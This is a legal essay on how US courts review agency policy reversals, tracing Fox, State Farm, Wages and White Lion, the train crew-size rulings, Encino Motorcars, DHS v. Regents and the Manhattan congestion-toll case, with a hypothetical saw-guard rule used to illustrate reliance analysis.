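Scalia gave two examples of when an agency does need a more detailed justification than it would for a policy made on a "blank slate". One is when people have come to rely on the old policy in serious ways, a subject with its own case law. The other is when the new policy "rests upon factual findings that contradict" those behind the old one. The agency then has to give a reasoned explanation for disregarding the earlier facts.

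The invented saw rule shows when this applies. Suppose the agency found, when it adopted the rule, that blade guards would prevent 400 serious injuries a year at a cost of $20 million. It now wants to repeal the rule and might justify the repeal in several ways.

- It now estimates that guards prevent only 100 injuries. This contradicts the old finding, so it has to explain what happened to the other 300. Perhaps most new saws stop by themselves when they touch skin, or the first study counted some injuries twice.
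- It still believes the figure of 400 but now puts the cost at $60 million. The old finding on injuries stands, and the agency has to explain the new cost estimate.
- It accepts both of the old figures and says that 400 injuries are not worth $20 million. Here it contradicts no finding. It has changed its judgment about how much safety is worth, and it needs good reasons for that and a statute that allows it.

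Under the third approach, the agency has no old data to refute, but it must say openly that it accepts 400 more injuries a year, which may be hard to defend under a statute meant to protect workers. An agency in that position will be tempted to adjust the injury figure instead, and the extra duty applies if it does.

An agency also can't escape the duty by making no new finding. In *State Farm*, NHTSA did not answer its own earlier finding about airbags. Explaining that case in a separate opinion in *Fox*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a change may be arbitrary if the agency "ignores or countermands" its earlier factual findings without a reasoned explanation. So a drafter should say whether the agency still accepts each finding that accompanied the old rule.

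### Why did you change?

Breyer and the three justices who joined him thought the majority required too little of agencies. In their view, an agency that changes a policy must show that the new policy is a good one and also answer the question "Why did you change?"

He imagined an official who has to decide which side of the road people should drive on and tosses a coin, since either side would do. That might be rational the first time, but it would not be rational to toss a coin again 25 years later and move everyone to the other side. The example doesn't really distinguish his view from the majority's. The majority would also reject the second toss, because a coin toss is not a good reason for the upheaval and because the country would by then have built its roads and cars around the first choice.

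Breyer wanted courts to apply the same standard of review when an agency changes its policy, while treating the change as one of the relevant circumstances. He accepted that an agency's only explanation may sometimes be that it now weighs the considerations differently. But if the old policy rested on findings of fact, a view of the law or a special need to coordinate with another agency, he would normally expect the agency to explain why that basis no longer controls.

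The majority and the dissent therefore agree about findings of fact. They disagree mainly about old policies that rested on something else, as the FCC's did. For decades the FCC had said that it did not punish single swearwords because it wanted to stay within what *Pacifica* allowed under the First Amendment. According to Breyer, when it changed the policy it addressed this concern only in a 28-word statement, made in two orders, that *Pacifica* had left the question open. He compared this to a *Hamlet* in which the prince disappears halfway through without explanation. Scalia replied, in a part of his opinion that only four justices supported, that *Pacifica* had drawn no constitutional line and that the FCC had spent more than 1,300 words explaining why its enforcement was constitutional.

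Breyer also found a gap of the kind the Court faulted in *State Farm*. The FCC had relied on bleeping now being easier, but it never asked whether small local stations could afford the equipment, which broadcasters said could cost up to $100,000 to install and run for a year. A station that couldn't afford it might stop showing council meetings and school football games live rather than risk fines of up to $325,000. Scalia, writing for four justices, answered that the FCC had promised to consider the facts of each case. Breyer seems to have the better argument here, since broadcasters had raised the problem and the FCC had said nothing about it.

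Kennedy cast the deciding vote. He agreed with Breyer that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind that determination. However, he voted for the FCC because its old policy had rested on its reading of a court decision, not on facts about broadcasting or its audience. The FCC had explained that it now read the decision differently, and Kennedy thought this explanation was sufficient, though not a model for agencies to follow.

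So five justices in *Fox* wrote or joined opinions that would make an agency confront its old reasons. Kennedy also joined the part of Scalia's opinion that sets out the test, and lower courts follow that test. For someone repealing a safety rule, the disagreement matters less than the 5–4 vote suggests, because agencies nearly always justify such rules with findings of fact about how many people are getting hurt and what would protect them. Scalia's exception for contradicted findings will therefore cover most repeals of safety rules, and in those cases an agency has to do much of what Breyer wanted. Scalia's and Breyer's approaches still differ widely when an agency adopted a rule because it thought the statute required it and later decides that the statute does not.

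### Data that an agency can get

The Second Circuit had also faulted the FCC for offering no evidence that a single swearword harms anyone. Scalia replied that no one could run the necessary study. Researchers would have to expose some children to indecent broadcasts for years, while shielding them from all other indecency, and keep a second group away from indecency altogether. He wrote that a court may set aside a decision because the agency didn't gather evidence it could readily obtain, such as the costs and benefits of airbags and automatic belts in *State Farm*, but may not insist on "obtaining the unobtainable". It was enough for the FCC to know that children copy what they hear. Congress had also already decided that indecent broadcasts were harmful.

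After *Fox*, an agency has a possible answer when a court asks, as in *State Farm*, why it did not look for more evidence before acting. It can say that nobody could produce the evidence, if that is true.

Breyer accepted that agencies don't always have to carry out full studies, but he pointed to existing evidence. One review of the research had concluded that children under twelve probably don't understand sexual language well enough for vulgar words to affect them. The FCC could have disagreed with the review, but did not discuss it or cite any studies of its own.

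The FCC had also predicted that under the old policy broadcasters could swear at all hours as long as they did it one word at a time. Breyer asked whether they had done this during the 25 years the policy was in force. Scalia called the prediction "an exercise in logic rather than clairvoyance" and suggested that broadcasters might have held back because the decisions confirming their freedom had come mostly from FCC staff. This is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning. The effect of swearing on children may be impossible to measure, but someone could have counted how often people swore on television. The majority instead deferred to the agency's prediction.

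An agency should therefore not describe its whole decision as one that data cannot settle. Most repeals depend on several factual claims, and usually at least one of them is easy to check. If the agency checks those claims and explains why it cannot check the others, it no longer needs a court as generous as the majority in *Fox*. Kennedy expected that some agencies would have years of experience under the old policy, while others would face circumstances so new that prediction is as hard as it was the first time.

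### When there was no position to change

The FCC had clearly changed its policy. Other agencies' changes can be harder to identify. In *Wages and White Lion*, the 2025 case on flavored e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had changed its position at all.

Since 2009, companies have needed the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, and more than 500 companies eventually applied for permission to sell over 6.5 million products. In 2021 it began rejecting flavored products in bulk. Two of the rejected companies argued that the FDA had not done what it told applicants it would do, and the full Fifth Circuit agreed.

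The justices unanimously threw out that ruling. They said that a court applying the change-in-position doctrine must decide whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it knew it was changing course and offered good reasons, taking account of any serious reliance on the old policy. They treated the repeal in *State Farm* and the tougher enforcement in *Fox* as clear examples of change. The companies said the FDA had reversed itself on four subjects.

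| Subject | What the FDA had said before | What it did in 2021 | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific studies | Several kinds of evidence might do if they were rigorous | Rejected literature reviews and a customer survey as too weak | No change |
| Comparisons | Compare the product with others, and justify the choice | Required a comparison with tobacco-flavored products | No change |
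| Type of device | Enforcement would focus on flavored cartridges, but also on other products likely to attract minors | Refused sweet flavors for refillable devices as well | No change, and good reasons even if there was one |
| Marketing plans | They would be "critical" | Did not evaluate them | The FDA did not contest the finding of error; the lower court had to reconsider whether it was harmless |

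The companies lost on the first subject because the FDA had been vague. At a public meeting in 2018, the FDA showed a slide stating that applicants needed "no specific studies". The justices read this in context to mean that many types of study might be enough. In guidance issued in 2019, the FDA warned that reviews of published literature were a weaker form of support. The Court found this guidance "largely noncommittal" and concluded that the FDA had made no promise it could break.

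The companies' best evidence was an internal FDA memo from July 2021, which called the lack of a randomized trial or a long-term study of the same users a "fatal flaw". The FDA later replaced the memo, then withdrew the replacement. It told the Court that the memos played no part in its reviews. The justices accepted this because courts presume that officials act properly, and the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

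On device type, the justices contrasted the FDA's guidance with the FCC's old policy. The FCC had given broadcasters a safe harbor for single swearwords and then removed it. The FDA had said which products it would pursue first, but had never said it would leave the rest alone. Its reasons would have been good enough in any case, because surveys showed that young people had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposables, and the FDA inferred that the flavor attracted them more than the device did.

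This approach gives agencies room to work out a policy in public, which applicants presumably prefer to silence. But it also rewards vagueness, because an agency that hedges can later tighten or loosen its approach, say that nothing has changed, and avoid the explanation it would have to give if it had committed itself clearly. Ralph Hall, a lawyer who advises clients on FDA policy, sees a related problem in his commentary on the case, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* Enforcement always fluctuates somewhat, he argues, and the ruling doesn't tell agencies or companies how large a shift must be before it counts as a change.

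It is also unclear whether the doctrine covers guidance at all. In footnote 5 of the opinion, the Court noted that it had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions agencies took in more formal settings. It had applied the doctrine at least once to a policy statement, in *DHS v. Regents*, but that statement had set up a standardized process much like deciding individual cases. Both sides in the e-cigarette case assumed that the doctrine covered nonbinding guidance, so the Court assumed it too, expressly without deciding the question. Hall points out that every modern FDA guidance document carries a notice saying that it binds nobody. An agency could argue from that notice that it doesn't have to explain why it abandoned the guidance. An agency repealing a rule that went through notice and comment can't make this argument, because the repeal is clearly a change in position.

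The 2025 opinion also restates the *Fox* test a little more leniently. Scalia had written that an agency "need not always" give a more detailed justification than it would for a new policy. The 2025 version drops "always" and mentions only the exception for reliance, leaving out the one for contradicting earlier factual findings. It would be risky to conclude that agencies may now contradict their old findings without comment, because elsewhere in the same opinion the justices quote the requirement to explain why an agency is disregarding the facts behind its earlier policy, and a federal appeals court still listed both exceptions in August 2026.

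### One-person trains: the same agency in both directions

That appeals court was reviewing a rule on the size of train crews. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, refused to regulate crew size in 2019 but did so in 2024. Courts reviewed both decisions, so the dispute helps test the claim in *State Farm* that the standard is the same whether an agency removes regulation or adds it.

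Freight crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the history in the Eleventh Circuit's *Union Pacific Railroad Co. v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), and some railroads have since moved to one. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. In 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum of two people on most trains, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe.

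In 2019 the FRA withdrew the proposal because it still had no such statistics. An agency can normally drop a proposal with little explanation, since it is only declining to act. But the FRA also announced that its decision preempted state laws on crew size, so states could no longer require a second person either. Two unions and three states challenged the decision in court.

In *Transp. Div. of Int'l Ass'n-SMART v. FRA* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, dismissed the unions' petition, granted those of California, Washington and Nevada, and vacated the withdrawal. The judges thought the withdrawal's "real and intended effect", as quoted in Trains magazine, was to authorize one-person crews across the country. Nobody who commented on a proposal for two-person crews could have expected that. The judges also found that the FRA had failed to address several safety concerns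 and had given no safety or economic reason for overriding the states. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that the agency wanted to change its position "without fully explaining its reasons", as FreightWaves reported in *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*. A second judge, Morgan Christen, would have decided the case on the lack of notice alone. According to the Washington State Attorney General, the ruling let the state's two-person crew law take effect.

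The FRA's 2024 rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, sets a minimum of two crew members, with exceptions for one-person operations that the agency does not consider a significant safety risk. The FRA publicly acknowledged changing its position since 2019 and gave two independent reasons. First, it had reconsidered research on how crew members share mental work, which it now thought it had underrated. Second, it pointed to longer trains, a rise in accidents caused by human error, and uncertainty about new automatic braking technology.

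Railroads challenged the rule, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the FRA had not changed a policy, because the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 withdrawal, leaving no policy to change. It added that even if the FRA had changed its position, it had explained itself well enough. The majority reasoned that an agency may sensibly revisit an analysis that a court has found arbitrary, and may respond to worrying trends. It did not require statistics showing that one-person crews cause accidents. Major crashes are rare and can be catastrophic, and requiring such statistics would have forced the FRA to wait for a number of them before it could act.

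In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch observed that the FRA itself had called the 2024 rule a change of position. Vacating the 2019 order had ended its legal effect, but she did not think it had erased the order's findings. The Ninth Circuit had never disputed the most important finding, the lack of evidence that two people are safer than one.

She also checked the dates of the supposedly new evidence. For longer trains, the FRA relied on a study from May 2019, the month of the withdrawal, which used data from 2008 to 2017. For the new technology, it relied on a 2009 report that it had already considered and found insufficient. Accidents from human error had increased since 2019, but the FRA had not shown that the number of people on board made a difference. She would have struck down the rule on this ground, and separately because the FRA's cost estimate left out the second person's wages.

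Branch is more persuasive on whether there was a change. The doctrine exists partly to stop agencies from quietly dropping inconvenient findings, and a finding is just as inconvenient after a court cancels the order for other reasons. The majority's fallback holding is stronger. *Fox* allows an agency to reach a different judgment on the same evidence if it says so and explains why. The FRA did say so, and it named a specific concern, that nobody would be there to notice and correct a lone engineer's mistakes. Its explanation was thin but probably sufficient under narrow review. It would have been stronger if the FRA had separated what it had learned since 2019 from what it had merely reconsidered.

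The railroads also attacked the rule's requirement for alerters, devices that sound an alarm and then brake the train if the engineer stops responding. Previously only locomotives that went faster than 25 miles an hour had needed one. The FRA now required them on slower freight trains too if there was only one person on board. The smaller railroads argued that the agency had in effect denied the change by describing itself as "not issuing conflicting statements". Branch also thought the FRA had arguably failed to show it knew it was changing its position. The majority looked at the explanation as a whole and disagreed. The FRA had discussed the new burden on slow trains at length, and nobody else would be on board to stop the train if a lone engineer collapsed.

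The two rulings are not a clean test of whether courts are harder on deregulation. The FRA had no good statistics in 2019 or in 2024, yet it lost when it favored one-person crews and won when it required two. But the cases came from different courts, and in 2019 the FRA had also overridden state laws without proper notice. According to Branch, the Ninth Circuit had no doubt that the agency could have withdrawn the proposal and done nothing more.

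Congress has told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to treat safety as its highest priority, and the Eleventh Circuit does not demand strict proof of cause and effect when a statute is precautionary. Under such a law, uncertainty about a danger is a better reason for keeping a safeguard than for removing one, even though courts formally apply the same standard of review to both decisions. If the FRA repeals the two-person rule, it will have to explain why its 2024 findings about long trains and human error no longer justify a second crew member.

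## Weighing what people built on the old policy: Encino Motorcars and DHS v. Regents

An agency that changes a policy also has to consider the people who relied on the old one. In *Fox*, Scalia gave serious reliance as a reason for requiring a fuller explanation, but it mattered little there because the FCC had imposed no penalties. The Supreme Court has since ruled against agencies partly on this ground in two cases. In *Encino Motorcars*, which concerned overtime pay at car dealerships, the agency knew that an industry had relied on its policy and gave almost no reason for dropping it. In *Regents*, an immigration case, the agency did not consider reliance at all.

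### Overtime at the car dealership

Federal law requires employers to pay most employees at least one and a half times their regular pay for hours beyond 40 a week. Congress exempted any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles" at a dealership. It is hard to say whether this covers service advisors, who listen to what customers say is wrong with their cars and sell them repairs, but don't sell or fix cars themselves.

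The Department of Labor changed its position several times over four decades on whether dealerships owed service advisors overtime, as Justice Kennedy recounted in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). A 1970 regulation said service advisors were not exempt from overtime rules. Courts disagreed, and the department accepted their view in a 1978 opinion letter. In 1987 it told its staff in a handbook to treat service advisors as exempt, and promised to revise the 1970 regulation "as soon as is practicable". It took 21 years to propose the revision. In 2011 it issued a final rule that did the opposite of what it had proposed, so dealers once again owed service advisors overtime. The final rule also left out the old regulation's express statement that service advisors were not exempt, which the government later attributed to a drafting mistake.

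Five current and former service advisors sued a Mercedes-Benz dealership in the Los Angeles area for overtime. They said they worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. at least five days a week and earned commissions instead of a salary or an hourly wage. The Ninth Circuit sided with them because it deferred to the 2011 rule. At the time, the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

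The Supreme Court refused to defer to the rule because the department had not explained its change of position. It sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to interpret the statute without relying on the rule. FindLaw lists six justices in the majority and two, Thomas and Alito, in dissent. The dissenters agreed that the rule deserved no deference but would have interpreted the exemption right away, in the dealership's favor. The Court adopted that interpretation two years later.

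### Why it was not enough to mention the dealers' reliance

The dealers' trade association had written that the industry relied on the 1978 position, and the department noted that comment when it issued the 2011 rule. The department also said it had "carefully considered all of the comments, analyses, and arguments" on both sides.

But the department gave almost no reasons for the new rule. It offered conclusions, stating that "the statute does not include such positions" and that it believed its interpretation was "reasonable" and "the appropriate approach". It did not answer the obvious question of why Congress would exempt dealership employees who sell cars but not those who sell repairs. Several commenters had supported its reading, but it did not say what in their comments, if anything, had persuaded it.

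Kennedy wrote that such a brief discussion might be enough in other circumstances, but it was not enough here because the industry had relied on the old policy for decades. Dealers and service advisors had negotiated pay on the understanding that no overtime was due, and the new rule could force "systemic, significant changes" to those arrangements. Dealers who did not adapt could also owe substantial sums.

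Kennedy acknowledged that two provisions might reduce the harm to dealers. A separate exemption covers some employees who earn commissions, and good-faith reliance on the agency's earlier position can be a defense to claims for past overtime. The department could have used both. If it had explained why selling repairs is neither selling nor servicing cars, pointed out that the commission exemption would spare many dealers, and given the rest a year to renegotiate pay, dealers could still have argued that it had misread the statute, but it would have been much harder to call the rule unexplained.

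Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately to prevent a broader reading of the case. She stressed that an agency departing from an earlier position faces no "heightened standard" of review. Reliance may "spotlight the inadequacy" of a poor explanation, but it "does not overwhelm good reasons for a policy change". Even if the new rule upset pay plans across the industry, the department could decide that the benefits of overtime pay outweighed that cost.

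Her point is easy to accept in principle but harder to apply. If a short explanation is enough when nobody has relied on a policy but not when an industry has, then reliance in practice raises what a court expects. The best way to reconcile this with her point is probably to say that the test stays the same but the agency has more to explain. Dealers' pay plans were part of the problem the department had to address, just as injuries are part of the problem for an agency that regulates saws.

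From 1978 to 2011, the exemption the dealers relied on appeared only in a letter and a staff handbook, while the regulation on the books still stated that service advisors were not exempt. Kennedy still gave weight to that reliance. The courts that had considered the question before 2008 had all agreed with the dealers, which made it more reasonable to trust the handbook over the regulation. A drafter who looks only at formal rules could therefore miss important policies that people might have relied on.

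### How DACA began and ended

The second case, which was much larger, concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced in June 2012. It was for people without legal status who had come to the United States as children, were under 31 in 2012 and had lived in the country continuously since 2007. They also had to be students, high-school graduates or honorably discharged veterans, and have no serious criminal record.

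Those who qualified received forbearance, a decision by the government not to deport them for two years, and could apply to renew it. They also became eligible for benefits that other regulations attach to such a decision, including permission to work, Social Security and Medicare. About 700,000 people took part.

In 2014 DHS announced a similar program, DAPA, for up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and lawful permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued before it started. The Fifth Circuit blocked it, holding that the immigration statute did not let DHS make millions of people eligible for work permits and public benefits. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left that ruling in place.

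After the change of administration, Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS in September 2017 that DACA had the same legal defects as DAPA. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended DACA. In her memorandum she summarized the court rulings and Sessions's letter and concluded that the program "should be terminated". DHS would take no new applications. People whose protection ran out within six months could renew it once, and everyone else's would expire.

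Recipients, states, universities and others sued, and three district courts ruled for them. In June 2020, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* that Duke's decision was arbitrary and capricious and that the courts had to vacate it.

All nine justices accepted that DHS had the power to end DACA. The government argued that judges could not review the decision, because courts normally let an agency decide not to enforce a law against someone. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that DACA was more than a choice not to enforce, because DHS had set up a standard application process and given the people it accepted access to benefits.

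The majority also did not decide whether DACA was lawful. By statute, DHS must follow the attorney general's view of immigration law, so Duke had to accept his conclusion that the program was illegal. She still had to decide what to do about it, and the majority found two faults in how she did so.

### The part of the program nobody had called illegal

The legal objection was to the benefits. The Fifth Circuit had called eligibility for benefits the core of the dispute over DAPA and noted that the states were not challenging the decision not to deport people. Sessions adopted that court's reasoning. So even if he was right, DHS could have stopped giving recipients work permits and Social Security while still declining to deport them.

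Duke ended both forbearance and the benefits but gave no reason for ending forbearance. Roberts treated this as the same mistake NHTSA made when it dropped airbags because of a flaw in seatbelts. The omission was more glaring here because forbearance was the main part of the program. Only one sentence of the three-page memorandum that created DACA dealt with work permits. The other benefits came from a separate regulation, which DHS could have amended without touching forbearance.

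The government answered that DHS could reasonably see forbearance and benefits as linked. "Perhaps," Roberts wrote, but a good reason for keeping the two together doesn't show that Duke had considered separating them. Justice Clarence Thomas, in the main dissent, objected that courts had never required an agency to take an unlawful program apart "piece by piece". He also doubted that the split would be easy, because DHS would have to explain why DACA recipients should lose benefits that other people with deferred deportation kept, and that decision would probably lead to another lawsuit.

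Thomas's practical objection is serious, and a version of it might have saved the decision if Duke had put it in her memorandum. She could have justified ending forbearance by writing that people who may stay but may not work would be in an impossible position, or that she did not want to exempt so large a group from deportation, whatever benefits they received.

### What the recipients had built

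The other fault was that Duke did not consider whether anyone had relied on DACA. The government argued that she did not need to, and did not claim that she had considered this.

The challengers said that since 2012, DACA recipients had enrolled in degree programs, started careers and businesses, bought homes, married and had children. Recipients had 200,000 children who were US citizens. Schools had taken recipients on as students and teachers, and employers had trained them. A group of 143 businesses estimated that replacing them would cost employers $6.3 billion. The challengers estimated that ending the policy would cost the economy $215 billion over ten years, and state and local governments $1.25 billion a year in taxes.

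The majority called these concerns "noteworthy" but not necessarily decisive, and it did not check the figures. It faulted Duke for not weighing the concerns, and Roberts wrote that making this "difficult decision was the agency's job." DHS could have concluded that reliance was unjustified, that it deserved little weight because the benefits were unlawful, or that other aims mattered more.

Roberts pointed out that Duke's own transition plan let some recipients renew for two more years, so she evidently thought she had some freedom in how to end the program. But she had used that freedom only to deal with "administrative complexities" for DHS. To help the recipients, he suggested, she could have let more people renew so that they had time to reorganize their lives, set later end dates for people in the middle of a degree, military service or medical treatment, or told immigration officers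 to give real weight to reliance in individual cases. DHS did not have to adopt any of these measures, but Duke should have considered whether something like them was possible.

### What a disclaimer is worth

The government and Thomas argued that nobody could reasonably rely on DACA, because DHS's 2012 memorandum stated that the program "conferred no substantive rights" and protection lasted only two years at a time.

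The majority held that such warnings are relevant to how strong a reliance interest is but don't automatically rule one out. It knew of no legal authority for treating them as conclusive, and it left the first assessment to the agency. A disclaimer therefore helps an agency that later discusses it. Duke could have pointed to the two-year limit and explained why nobody should have planned beyond it. A court would then have reviewed her judgment about how much the warning mattered. Because she didn't mention it, the government's lawyers had no such judgment to defend.

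DHS's earlier statements in court supported Thomas better than the wording of the memorandum did. DHS had told the Fifth Circuit that it could end deferred action at any time. In 2016 it told the Supreme Court that it had "absolute discretion to revoke deferred action unilaterally, without notice or process". In his view, DHS could hardly be required to study reliance that it had always said it would ignore. This supports giving the reliance less weight, but it seems a weaker reason for giving it none, because 700,000 people did build lives around the program, and DHS had created it partly because they knew "only this country as home".

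### Can anyone rely on an unlawful policy?

Thomas mainly argued that DACA was unlawful from the start, because Congress had set out in detail who may stay in the country and DHS had no power to add a large new group. He also thought DHS should have used notice and comment to create it. If DACA was unlawful, "no amount of reliance" could justify continuing it, and studying reliance would be pointless. An agency that kept an unlawful program going to spare the people who depended on it would be breaking the law again, and a court would have to stop it.

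Roberts replied that the finding of illegality did not settle how to end the program. Sessions had advised an orderly wind-down, and DHS had already extended some people's benefits for its own convenience. The government did not argue that extending benefits for the recipients' sake would be unlawful. Thomas answered in a footnote that whether the wind-down was lawful is a separate question from whether DHS had to consider reliance before ending the program.

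His argument is strong against keeping an unlawful policy indefinitely, but much less convincing against considering how quickly to end it, particularly when the agency has chosen to end it gradually. The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since the majority expressly allowed DHS to give "no or diminished weight" to reliance on benefits that it considers unlawful. An agency in this position may need only a few paragraphs on reliance, provided it writes them when it acts.

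### Reasons that came nine months late

DHS did eventually write about reliance. In April 2018 the district court in Washington, D.C., found Duke's explanation inadequate but gave DHS 90 days to issue a new decision with a fuller one. In June, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memorandum of her own. Roberts (2020), in his majority opinion in *Regents*, set out the three reasons she gave:

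1. DACA was illegal, as Sessions had concluded.
2. Even if it was not, its legality was doubtful enough that DHS should avoid it.
3. Ending it was good policy. Relief for whole classes of people should come from Congress, DHS preferred to decide case by case, and it wanted to show that it would enforce immigration law against everyone.

She also acknowledged the recipients' "asserted reliance interests" but found that they did not outweigh these reasons.

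The majority refused to consider the new reasons in Nielsen's memorandum. When a court finds an explanation inadequate, an agency may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, for which it can give new reasons. Nielsen had written that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision, so she was limited to Duke's only reason, which was illegality. Nielsen's doubts about legality were a different reason, because an agency can choose to keep a policy whose legality it doubts but presumably has to act on one it knows to be illegal. Her policy reasons did not appear in Duke's memorandum.

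Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have upheld the decision based on Nielsen's memorandum. He read the rule against after-the-fact reasons as barring lawyers from inventing justifications that the responsible official never adopted, and Nielsen was the responsible official. He found it odd to ignore her explanation and then send the case back to her department for one, and he expected the ruling to achieve only delay. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". If an agency could add reasons during a lawsuit, challengers would have to contest reasons that kept changing, and the public could not be sure that the stated reasons were the real ones.

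Kavanaugh had a point about this case, since Nielsen could have avoided the problem with a slightly different document. If she had issued a new decision ending DACA and given the same reasons, the majority would have had to review them, including her paragraph on reliance. But the rule is easy to follow once an agency knows about it. After losing in court, an agency should decide whether its original reasons are enough to justify the decision, and make a new decision if they aren't. A new decision takes more work for a formal safety rule than it would have for DACA, because a new repeal normally needs another round of notice and comment.

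### Reliance that is too weak to count

In *Wages and White Lion*, the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court held that relying on a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance. The companies had read the FDA's enforcement priorities as a sign that it would leave their products alone.

DACA, the policy in *Regents*, was also about whom to enforce the law against, but DHS had accepted applications from named individuals, promised each of them two years without deportation, and made them eligible for work permits. The FDA had made no such promise to anyone. The different results seem to depend on how definite the commitment was and whether the agency made it to particular people. Cases in between will be hard, such as when an agency announces that it won't enforce a rule against a whole industry until a certain date.

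### The Manhattan tolls

A federal district court in New York applied these principles in March 2026, in a dispute over congestion pricing. Since January 5, 2025, most vehicles have paid a toll to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Roads built with federal aid must normally be free, so New York needed federal permission. It received permission in November 2024 through an agreement under a federal pilot program, after five years of discussions and environmental study. The tolls are meant to reduce traffic and support $15 billion of investment in public transit.

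On February 19, 2025, the new transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, sent New York's governor a four-page letter withdrawing the approval. He concluded that the statute did not allow tolls that drivers cannot avoid by taking another route, or tolls set mainly to raise money for transit. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit, sued the same day.

In *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy* (2026), Judge Lewis Liman vacated the withdrawal, holding that Duffy had misread the statute and had no power to end the agreement at will. He also ruled for the MTA on the separate ground of reliance. The bridge and tunnel authority that runs the tolls had spent over $500 million setting up the system and had borrowed $1.378 billion that it planned to repay from toll revenue. The Department of Transportation had known of the plans since 2019. Liman wrote that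 Duffy had to assess these interests, decide whether they were significant and weigh them against competing concerns. He concluded that a short letter sent a few weeks after Duffy's confirmation did not do so.

Duffy's lawyers argued that he could ignore the MTA's reliance because it was unreasonable. Liman rejected this on several grounds:

- The program was only a "pilot", they said. But in his view, the word describes the scale of a project and not how long it lasts, and many pilots need years to produce results.
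- The previous administration had rushed the agreement through in its last days. But the MTA had started spending long before the election, and the federal government had supported this type of toll under several presidents.
- The debt did not depend on the tolls, because the authority's general revenues backed it. Liman answered that it had borrowed the money because it expected the tolls to continue, and would have to repay it whatever happened.

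Part of his reasoning is less convincing. The debt included a $500 million loan that the authority took out in May 2025, more than two months after Duffy's letter. Liman saw no reason for the authority to have changed its behavior because of a legal view that no court had tested. Money borrowed after the government has reversed a policy is hard to describe as reliance on that policy, though Liman's view may be sensible as business advice. The ruling doesn't depend on the loan, since Liman considered the money spent on the toll system enough by itself. He also wrote that the duty to explain is "heightened" when an agency departs from past practice, which is hard to reconcile with *Fox* and with Ginsburg's opinion in *Encino*. This also made little difference, because Duffy's letter contained no discussion of reliance that could have met even the ordinary standard.

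Duffy's later reasons also had the same problem as Nielsen's memorandum. In April 2025, with the lawsuit under way, he wrote again and gave "policy concerns" as an independent reason, mainly that the toll hurt drivers on low and middle incomes. Liman ruled that this came too late, because in February Duffy had mentioned such concerns only to explain why he was reviewing the law. Liman added that the reasons would have failed anyway. According to the record, 98% of low-income workers with jobs in the toll zone do not commute by private car, and Duffy did not mention the discounts for those who do.

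This is one district judge's ruling on an agreement with a state, not on the repeal of a safety rule. *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case* (Transport Topics) reported that the government could appeal and that Judge Liman had declined to forbid future attempts to end the tolls.

### How to assess reliance

Taken together, the cases suggest a procedure that an agency can follow before it publishes a repeal.

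1. **Find out who relied on the policy.** The agency can ask directly in its notice of the proposed repeal and search its own files for permits, agreements and correspondence. It should look at letters and handbooks as well as formal rules.
2. **Judge how serious the reliance is.** How much did people commit, and can they undo it? Was it reasonable to expect the policy to last? Disclaimers, expiry dates and pending lawsuits all bear on this.
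3. **Consider softer measures.** These include a later effective date, a gradual phase-out, and exceptions for people in the middle of something they can't easily stop.
4. **Weigh what is left against the aims of the repeal.** The agency then has to write down the result and the reasons for it.

In *Regents*, the majority required only the first, second and fourth steps. Taking the third step before the fourth makes sense because a longer transition may remove most of the hardship, leaving the agency less to justify.

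The invented saw rule can illustrate this. Suppose it has been in force for eight years when the agency decides to repeal it.

| Who relied | What they did | How serious it is | Possible softer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that makes blade guards | Built a factory with a ten-year loan | High: it can't recover the money, and the rule had no end date | Phase the rule out over several years |
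| A large saw maker | Redesigned its saws with built-in guards | Moderate: it spent the money but can still sell the saws | Probably none |
| A sawmill | Bought guards after the agency proposed the repeal, though it had another year to comply | Low: it knew the rule might end | None |
| A state | Dropped its own saw rule because the federal one was stricter | High: workers there would have no rule at all | Delay the repeal until the state legislature can act |

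The agency may repeal the rule even if it finds that the guard maker will go bankrupt, but it has to acknowledge this and explain why the savings to sawmills are worth it. The explanation would be weaker if a two-year delay could have saved the company at little cost and the agency never considered one.

### The people a safety rule protects

The saw rule exists to protect workers, but none of the four parties in the table is a worker. The people a safety rule protects usually have the most to lose from its repeal, so it matters whether they can have reliance interests too. The Supreme Court did not decide this for a safety rule in any of the cases discussed here.

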